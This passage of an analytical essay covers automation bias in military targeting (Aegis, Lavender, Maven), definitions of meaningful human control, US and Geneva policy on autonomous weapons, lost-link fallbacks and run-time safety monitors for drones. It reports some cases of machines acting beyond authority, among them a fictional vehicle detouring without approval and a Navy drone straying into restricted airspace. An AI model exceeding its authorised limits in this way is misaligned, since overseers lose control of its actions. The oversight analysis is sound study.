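Aegis displayed the aircraft's correct height and code but did not identify it as an airliner, and the crew misread the display rather than overruling it. Kahn and colleagues oversimplify when they call this a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The misreading was partly the fault of the display, which gave height as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them.

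People also make such mistakes without automation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He gave the order to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that flagged contradictions between these sources might have changed the outcome.

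A general rule to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado but not Flight 655, where more trust might have helped. Both crews needed a source of information that did not contain the same error, such as a full picture of friendly flights or a working check of the airline schedule, and enough time to consult it.

### Approving targets in seconds

Software that recommends targets to people raises the same problem, even when no unmanned vehicle is involved. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. At 20 seconds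 each, one officer could approve about 180 targets an hour, and at that error rate about 18 of them would be mistakes.

The Israeli army denied this and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think that the reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of certainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the officers were following a policy, and better-trained officers would have approved mostly the same targets.

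Armed forces use software to find and recommend targets faster. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American Army unit using the Maven Smart System did with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran in 2026. How carefully people check the software's recommendations is still disputed. Armed forces do not publish how long reviewers take or how many recommendations they reject, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review is careful or a formality.

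The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress held a hearing on 16 September 2026, and its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The experiments make that plausible, but the testimony, as reported, included no measurements of how often it happens.

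### Which remedies work

Telling people to check an automated aid's instructions helps little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. With ordinary training, they followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those told during training that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the word "verify" to the on-screen instructions had no effect. Only explaining automation bias clearly helped, though students who received the explanation still followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions. None of the measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to report them.

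In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not help either, which suggests that bringing back Uber's second operator might not have been enough. But Skitka's second crew members also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A second operator with no other task might notice more, at least for the first half hour.

Practice with the real task has better support. Bainbridge recommended that operators briefly control the process by hand in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impossible. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who took back manual control for ten minutes midway through a session detected more automation failures afterwards.

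Varying the work can also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Making a drone less reliable for this reason would not be sensible, and Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting such a system. Airport security varies the work without making the equipment less reliable. Its X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. A drone control station could likewise insert false targets, which would also show how often each supervisor catches them.

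Another approach is to automate less and leave part of the task to the operator. Endsley and Kiris found that people stayed more aware when they kept more control. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence for intermediate automation as mixed. Automating less also gives up some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

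Making people think before they accept an answer helps somewhat. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants who had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's, or ask for it relied less on wrong advice than participants who received only explanations. They also liked these designs less. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy. Requiring a written reason for each approval might have a similar effect, but writing one can easily become a habit. Bainbridge observed that operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Giving an answer first does not always prevent errors either, since many of Horowitz and Kahn's participants did so and still switched to wrong advice.

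Of the popular remedies, explanations from the software have the weakest record. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different explanations changed how often people relied on an AI but not how accurately they decided. People were best at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone. In *AI Knows Best?*, wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Rosbach's experts also saw explanations next to the AI's estimates, and the 7% of harmful reversals still happened. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A supervisor needs evidence to compare with the answer, such as the camera image or a second sensor.

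In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's point to training, procedures and better design, arguing that these remedies can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. For example, an operator who must complete a checklist for every approval has less time to look at the target.

These remedies also need time, which the guard facing ten drones does not have. Bainbridge thought a supervisor could not usefully help with failures that develop within a few seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

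## What makes human control meaningful

Bainbridge accepted that a machine may have to act before its supervisor can, as long as its response is reliable. But a reliable machine can still do something that nobody wanted and nobody will answer for. People also need enough understanding, time and power over a system to be answerable for what it does, which is usually called "meaningful human control". How much they need, and whether they must have a chance to step in, is still disputed.

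### Where the phrase comes from

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It was useful in diplomacy because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it meant. The phrase still doesn't appear in the law of war, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

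Definitions of meaningful human control overlap. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four common elements from earlier reviews. First, operators need training and clear information. Second, they need a way to intervene and enough time to understand the situation before they do. Third, developers must have tested the system and found it predictable. Fourth, someone must be accountable at every stage from design to retirement.

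The best-known philosophical account, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology published in 2018, has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the result.

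Suppose a clinic sends medicine by drone and wants the patient to get it without anyone being hurt. The drone tracks those reasons if it waits when children run onto the landing spot instead of landing anyway. Tracing fails if the clinic doesn't know how the drone detects people and the manufacturer never considered landings near a school.

Neither condition mentions a stop button. Liu and Xu explain that the account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call this kind of control "guidance control". Their example is a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She turns right because she wants to, and the instructor lets her, but he would have forced the car right if she had tried anything else. She guided the car even though she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

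Tracking is still a demanding condition. A landmine fails it because the mine cannot respond to the difference between a soldier and a child. An attack that a person approves can also fail it if automation bias leads the person to accept every target the software suggests.

It is also hard to measure. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score for cyber weapons, with weights that they describe as illustrative:

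control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × predictability + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Each item runs from 0 to 1. They point out that a weapon with 0.6 for override and 1 for everything else scores 0.88 overall, just above their pass mark of 0.875 for a target that is probably civilian. Yet they want at least 0.93 for override, so they also check each item separately. A single number for control has much the same defect as a single number for autonomy, because a high total can hide a missing part.

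### Judgment and command as alternatives

American policy uses "judgment" instead of "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper, no single level is appropriate everywhere, and the level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require a person to steer it or approve each shot.

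This describes what a ship's captain does when switching on an automatic gun, and it avoids the mistake of treating manual operation as proof of control. But it is weak because "appropriate" sets no minimum, so an officer could think carefully for an hour and then launch a weapon that searches for targets for a week.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command". They argue that an enemy will jam the links on which control depends, that waiting for people gives up the speed advantage of automation, and that it makes little sense to build autonomous machines and then supervise their every move. They base their proposal on mission command, which many Western armies use with human subordinates. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the subordinate.

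Hepworth and colleagues credit an earlier version of the idea to a 2023 paper by Devitt, which borrowed from medicine. Patients can write down in advance which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak. Commanders could similarly specify what a machine may do in a range of situations.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, prioritises concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it proceeds based on the commander's overall aim. Approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway through the detour.

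The story makes the proposal look safer than it is. The vehicle exceeded its authority, although few people would object to a slightly longer drive to save a life. If a drone had been restricted to attacking within a certain area, the same initiative would have let it attack outside that area. A commander can give a human subordinate such freedom partly because they share training and a general sense of what matters, and because a court can punish the subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines and that shared understanding applies only in part. They are right that a chain of human decisions precedes every deployment, so there is always someone to hold responsible, but that person may have had no way to foresee what the machine would do.

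| Standard | What people have to do | Must they be able to step in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four common elements of meaningful human control | Understand, supervise, test and answer for the system | Yes |
| Tracking and tracing | Make the system respond to their reasons, and understand it | Not necessarily |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon | Not for every shot |
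| Meaningful human command | Set the purpose, the limits and when to report back | Not if the link fails |

According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN expert group has moved to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase includes both "judgement" and "control" but does not resolve the disagreement about human intervention.

### Does speed take control away?

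The argument that fast systems escape human control is short:

1. People control a system only if they can intervene while it is acting.
2. A fast enough system finishes before anyone can intervene.
3. So nobody controls a fast system.

The view that humans must exercise control while a system is in use has serious support. Nayak and colleagues report that the researchers Roff and Moyes, who brought the concept of meaningful human control into the UN debate, require deliberate human judgement over each engagement. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier decisions cannot replace control during use, and that armed forces may therefore have to run autonomous systems at human speed. The reasoning is that only someone present at the time can know the facts then.

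But the first step is too strong as a general definition of control. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, without any input from the driver. Few people would call airbags uncontrolled, because engineers decided in advance which crashes should set them off and tested the result. Ekelhof, whom Nayak and colleagues also cite, makes a related point about armed forces, where planners, lawyers and commanders exercise control over the days or weeks before anyone fires a weapon.

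The second step is true of single actions but often false of whole deployments. If a warship's automatic gun has about six seconds to open fire, the crew cannot usefully review that engagement. But they can switch the gun off before the next engagement, or an hour before any engagement, when a friendly helicopter takes off. So even if control requires a chance to intervene, it matters whether people need that chance during every shot or only between shots.

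### Control exercised before launch

The strongest reply to the argument is that people can control a fast weapon by setting limits before it is used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended such limits in 2021. Its *Autonomous weapons* lists limits on the type of target, duration, area and scale of use, and on the situation, for example by allowing use only where no civilians are present. Under the reply, these limits replace supervision when it is impossible, but the ICRC wants them in addition to supervision.

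A rough formula shows what each limit does. Suppose a drone searches an area for military trucks and examines every vehicle once. The number of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for targets is, on average,

mistakes = p × (d × A + r × T)

where p is the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target, d is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A is the area, r is the number of further vehicles that arrive per hour, and T is the duration in hours. The number of warheads sets an upper limit on how many of these mistakes become attacks.

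If a drone searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour, with 50 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, another 100 arriving per hour and an error rate of 2%, it will make an average of 0.02 × (200 + 50), or five, mistakes, though a drone with a single warhead can make at most one fatal mistake per mission. If the commander limits the search to one square kilometre and six minutes, and the smaller area halves the arrivals, the average falls to 0.02 × (50 + 5), or about one mistake. If the commander also restricts the targets to tanks, and the software mistakes only one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, the average falls to about one mistake in 18 missions.

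People's decisions cut the expected harm by a factor of about 90, even though nobody intervened in any of these missions. Such decisions give people real control over the outcome, however fast the weapon is.

Meaningful human control depends on knowing the drone's error rate and area limit before launch, and whether they will hold in use. An error rate measured on a test range may not hold in fog or among decoys. An area limit holds only while the drone's position data is accurate, and false satellite signals can put the drone outside the area while its software places it inside. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

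According to the ICRC, armed forces use autonomous weapons mostly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Their record is therefore encouraging evidence for combining limits with supervision, but little evidence about limits alone. Mines, which are simple autonomous weapons, have had far looser limits and no supervision, and they have killed and maimed civilians for decades.

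### The world changes after launch

Limits can also go out of date. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers. If it goes back to carrying civilians before the strike, it is protected again, although it looks the same to a camera. A person watching might notice who gets on, but a weapon launched an hour earlier to find buses of that type would still attack it.

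The law of war distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from ordinary objects that become military targets through their use, purpose or location. A tank's status seldom changes, but a bus can become a target, or stop being one, in minutes. People's status can change even faster, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Even a strike on a tank may be unlawful if a crowd has gathered around it, because the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain.

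How much this matters depends on how long the weapon runs after someone last checked. Suppose a scout sees that a petrol station is empty, and cars arrive at random, one every two minutes on average. The chance that none has arrived after t minutes is

chance = e^(−t/2)

The chance that the scout's check still holds is 92% after ten seconds, but less than one in 20,000 after 20 minutes. The check is therefore good evidence for a weapon that strikes within seconds, but almost worthless for a drone that takes 20 minutes to arrive.

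Older weapons also operate for a time without human control. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour toward a building that people enter in the meantime. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly cite these cases against the view that any such period is unacceptable. But a gunner has chosen one place and can ask beforehand who is likely to be there, while someone who sends a drone to look for a class of object has to ask that about every place where such an object might be.

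The objection is therefore about how long the weapon acts on old information rather than how fast it acts. High speed can even help, because conditions have less time to change between the human decision and its effect.

### A ship, a city and a delivery drone

People can control a ship's automatic anti-missile gun even though no one can stop a burst in time. The captain approves the criteria for a threat in advance and switches on automatic fire. Missiles are always military targets, there are few civilians at sea, and each engagement lasts seconds. The crew can see the wider situation and switch the gun off between engagements. What the gun responds to matches the crew's aim of destroying missiles and sparing everything else, and a person who understands the gun is accountable for it.

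Whether the gun is under adequate human control depends on the crew's attention, the criteria for a threat and the location. Suppose a friendly aircraft comes within range every two hours on average, at random times. If the gun stays in automatic mode for four hours, the chance that at least one comes is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second takes a minute to cover the last 3,600 metres, which gives an alert crew time to hold fire. If the crew is asleep, or the criteria are so broad that they include helicopters, the gun is not under adequate control. The criteria would also need to be much tighter in a busy strait near an airport than on the open ocean.

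An operator launches a drone to look for a class of object in a city, such as fuel tanks, as Ukrainian investigators say happened in Zaporizhzhia. The drone flies for 20 minutes with no link, and nobody sees the place again before the attack. Fuel tanks are usually civilian, and people come and go around them. The drone responds to the shape of a fuel tank but to none of the facts that determine whether attacking it is justified. The operator can be blamed for launching the drone but doesn't control which people die.

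This verdict does not depend on the drone's speed. The drone is much slower than a missile, and with a working link an operator would have had minutes to call it off. A link would help if the operator could see the surroundings and had time to understand them. It would also help if the operator chose one tank from live pictures seconds before the strike, because the drone would then only be steering itself to a target that a person had just checked. Limiting the drone to armoured tanks would solve one problem but not the danger to bystanders. Relying on limits set beforehand would be much easier to justify in an evacuated area where only military vehicles remain.

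A delivery drone flying at 25 metres per second and a helicopter flying at 60 are approaching each other head-on. If the drone's sensors detect the helicopter at one kilometre, the two aircraft would meet in about 12 seconds. A pilot supervising dozens of drones might not notice the helicopter in that time. The drone avoids it by descending 30 metres in about six seconds, without a pilot's approval.

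Here too, nobody can reliably intervene, and an intervention would probably add little. Everyone involved wants the same thing, the aviation authorities and the company have already agreed that drones give way to crewed aircraft, and little can change in six seconds. People control the drone through its design and testing. They would lose that control if the descent took the drone into power lines or a crowd, if 20 drones all descended to the same height, or if the company had changed the detection software without retesting it.

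| Example | Could a person stop the single action? | How old is the last human check? | Verdict | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's gun | No | Seconds, if the crew is watching | Controlled | An inattentive crew, broad criteria, crowded airspace |
| Drone in a city | No, for lack of a link | 20 minutes or more | Not controlled | A usable link, a specific target checked just before the strike, an evacuated area |
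| Delivery drone | Rarely | Before the flight, but the rule still applies | Controlled | Unsafe ground below, many drones at once, untested software |

Fast systems can still be under human control. Limits set beforehand are enough when the relevant facts are stable or someone monitors them, the system can detect the facts that matter, and one response is right in nearly every case. If any of these conditions fails, a person must be able to step in; otherwise, nobody controls what the system does.

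### The American rules

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 the president ordered another update, due by early September, but no revised text seems to have appeared by early December.

The directive doesn't ban any class of autonomous weapon. It requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Operators need training and a display they can readily understand. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, developers must test it again. Although the directive's term is "judgment", these rules largely match the common elements of meaningful human control, except that they don't include a general right to intervene.

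Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and it needs a similar approval before its first use. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

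Most semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, also avoid the review. The physicist Mark Gubrud objected in 2015 that this category leaves room for weapons that identify their own targets. Much depends on how narrowly the Pentagon reads "specific". A column of tanks watched by a scout is a specific group, but "any fuel tank in the city" shouldn't count as one.

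Congress has mostly asked for information. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must report any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Members can therefore learn that officials waived a review, but these provisions don't let them stop the weapon.

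The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use far more unmanned systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president a nominee for commander, and until 1 October 2027 to begin the command's initial operations. Creating such a command requires legislation, and the planners are to confer with Congress about its powers by the end of 2026. If Congress doesn't act, the memo provides for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

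The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. It doesn't mention human judgment, but the directive applies across the department, so it would cover the new command. The practical risk is to the review process, because a command under pressure to move fast will have more weapons to review and more reason to request waivers.

### What the Red Cross wants

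An advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026) supports a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. For other weapons, the ICRC wants the limits on target, area, duration and situation, together with supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. Its proposals would thus allow the ship's gun but prohibit sending a drone to find fuel tanks in a city.

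In the August working paper, the ICRC says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objects on ethical grounds to reducing human life to data and sensor operations.

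An army under attack could object that a ban would deny it a useful defence in places that civilians left long ago, such as parts of the front in Ukraine. This objection addresses the risk to civilians better than the risk to soldiers who are trying to surrender. A person may easily see that a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is surrendering, but nobody has shown that a small drone can recognise every way people surrender.

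### The Geneva conference

Most of the international debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2026 its expert group drafted possible rules, including requirements for human judgement and control. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although it did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) states that the group adopted a heavily weakened report in September.

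At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

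The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that the member states will not decide whether it should be binding until after the drafting. A binding protocol is still possible, but any member, including Russia and the United States, can block one.

The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. The argument from existing law has some merit. The ICRC also holds that current rules apply whatever the technology and already prohibit some autonomous weapons, such as those that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

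Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody wrote those rules with automated targeting in mind. The ICRC adds that states disagree about which limits follow from the rules. In the case of the drone in the city, everyone accepts that attackers must take precautions to protect civilians, but existing law doesn't say how recently someone must have looked at the target area or how large that area may be. The ICRC also argues that clear rules would spare developers expensive redesigns.

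Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. According to JURIST, midway through the conference the campaign counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The convention has fewer than 130 members, so the first count must include countries with no vote there.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. Both the praise and the criticism are understandable, because the group is now tasked with producing an instrument, not just holding more discussions, but is no longer explicitly instructed to include prohibitions.

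Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this when the convention's members failed to agree on one, and the result was the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, five European members that border Russia decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

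## How automatic fallback works

Treaties and directives can require that a person be able to step in, but nobody can if the link has failed or the vehicle must act faster than a person can respond. The vehicle then needs a fallback, a behaviour it switches to by itself when it cannot carry on normally.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. The instructor knew what to do but could act only through the unconscious pilot. At about the third call, software on the student's jet rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A remote supervisor whose link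 has failed is equally unable to intervene.

A fallback has to detect that normal operation has failed, choose a safe state, and reach that state with whatever still works. Suppose a six-rotor delivery drone loses a motor over a town. Its software detects the failure because the drone turns less than commanded. The software chooses an empty car park to land in, since the depot is too far away for the remaining thrust, and flies the drone there slowly on five motors.

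A fallback doesn't work if it depends on something that has also failed. Jamming often blocks satellite positioning along with the command link, so a drone that needs satellite positioning to return home may lose the link and its fallback at the same time.

### Safe states

A vehicle that hasn't yet broken a safety limit may already be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, when brakes can't stop it in time. A state is safe only if the vehicle can keep avoiding harm from there, and whether it can depends on the kind of vehicle.

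| System | Usual safe state | When that state is not safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | Stopped, preferably at the roadside | On a railway crossing, in fast traffic, or with a person underneath |
| Multicopter | Hovering, then landed | Above water, a crowd or a busy road |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circling at a safe height, then landed | When fuel is low or other aircraft are at that height |
| Weapon | Attack aborted | When holding fire lets an incoming missile hit |

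A car can stay parked for hours, but an aircraft can hover or circle only until its battery or fuel runs out, so it also needs somewhere to land.

For a weapon, aborting can mean holding fire or, if it is already in flight, turning away toward empty ground. This does little harm to the mission when the target is a bridge, because the bridge can be attacked later. But a weapon that comes down without exploding can still injure whoever finds it.

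### When the link fails

The operator or manufacturer of a drone stores a lost-link procedure before the flight. Most procedures combine some of these steps:

1. Wait. Many dropouts last only a moment, and a drone that turned for home at every one would never finish a job. But at 20 metres per second, a ten-second wait takes it another 200 metres unless it stops or circles.
2. Climb. Height often restores the link by clearing the hills or buildings in between. It can also put the drone in the way of other aircraft.
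3. Return. The drone flies to a stored point, usually where it took off. It needs a position estimate and enough energy. At an airspeed of 15 metres per second, 5 km takes 5.6 minutes in still air and 10.4 minutes against a wind of 7 metres per second. In war, flying straight home can also show an enemy where the crew is.
4. Land. A drone that can't get home uses a prepared site or comes down where it is.
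5. End the flight. As a last resort, the drone stops its motors or opens a parachute, so that it comes down before it reaches people or an airport.

EU product rules require many small drones to have a predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces danger to others. Predictability matters because air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear only if they know where the drone will go.

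The procedure itself failed on 2 August 2010, when the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter of about 1.4 tonnes, at Patuxent River in Maryland. The operators lost the link about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter should have returned to the airfield, but it flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was still about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, and the Navy restricted Fire Scout flights.

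Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reports that the helicopter should have circled, but the Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* described an immediate return. The Navy blamed a software fault, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action also contributed.

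Fallback software runs so rarely that a fault in it can go unnoticed for hundreds of normal flights. Testers can find such faults by cutting the link on purpose, in many phases of flight, over ground where a failure will hurt nobody. The second ground station saved the Fire Scout because it did not depend on the faulty procedure. In September 2009, by contrast, the US Air Force lost control of one of its Reapers over Afghanistan and had to bring it down, as Engadget also notes.

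### A simple controller behind a complex one

A lost link is easy to detect, but it is harder to notice when a complex controller is still running and steering toward danger. Run-time assurance, the kind of safety monitor that flew on the X-62A, deals with this second case.

The best-known design, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a flaw in the usual protection, running the same program on several computers and following the majority. With three computers, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it. If engineers upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new version has a bug.

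Simplex instead keeps a trusted controller running beside the new one. The two don't have to give the same commands, as long as each keeps the plant within its limits. Sha and colleagues compare this to an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin, which are very different but both keep passengers alive. The new controller runs the plant until a monitor detects the plant getting too close to a limit, and then the trusted controller takes over.

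Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting task. A company has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. It runs the fast program first and checks that the list is in order, which is easy. If the check fails or time runs out, it uses the slow program instead, so the answer is always right and usually quick.

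A steering command has no such easy check, so the monitor works out whether the simple controller could still recover the vehicle after the command takes effect. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is complex and whose secondary controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

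Engineers can therefore replace the complex controller, or let it adapt, without repeating the proof. The proof does depend on the simple part. Sha requires that this part works correctly, that it always runs on time, and that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it.

Sharing a computer can break these conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a fault in the operating system can crash the monitor or the safety controller, leaving the vehicle unprotected. A separate computer reduces that risk but adds weight and cost. Simplex also moves much of the difficulty from the controller to the switching rule. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep-learning systems, points out that engineers have to devise a new rule for every use.

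### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this approach into requirements for unmanned aircraft. Its F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), surrounds an unverified "complex function" with four verified parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for problems, a recovery function supplies safe commands, and a switch determines which commands reach the aircraft. The complex function can be a neural network, a commercial part that never went through aviation certification, or a human pilot.

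The standard uses two boundaries, one inside the other. Crossing the inner one activates the recovery function, and crossing the outer one means the protection has failed. The gap between them must be wide enough to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Designers also have to work out the conditions in which the monitor can recognise trouble and those in which the recovery function can deal with it. They may rely on the system only where the two overlap. Suppose a drone can detect another aircraft at any height but escapes by diving 100 metres. Below 100 metres, it can still detect the aircraft but does not have enough room to dive.

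Two dangers can also arise at once. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system with separate monitors might pull up first and cross the boundary as it climbs. An integrated system could look for a climbing turn that avoids both dangers, but it would take longer to develop and cost much more.

ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. If the function misbehaves every few minutes, the aircraft will spend its flight recovering instead of doing its job. Designers can use the standard to seek approval, but meeting it does not guarantee approval. When ASTM wrote the 2021 version, which it still lists as current, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

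### How far above the floor to act

An altitude floor shows how wide the gap between the two boundaries must be. Suppose a drone is descending at 50 metres per second, its monitor and controls take 0.5 seconds to respond, and it can then slow its descent at 20 m/s². This is the stopping-distance formula turned on its side:

height lost = 50 × 0.5 + 50² ÷ (2 × 20) = 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 metres

The monitor must act at least 87.5 metres above the floor. The required height changes greatly with the assumptions.

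| Case | Lost during the delay | Lost during recovery | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 25 m | 62.5 m | 87.5 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 50 m | 62.5 m | 112.5 m |
| Recovery at only 10 m/s² | 25 m | 125 m | 150 m |
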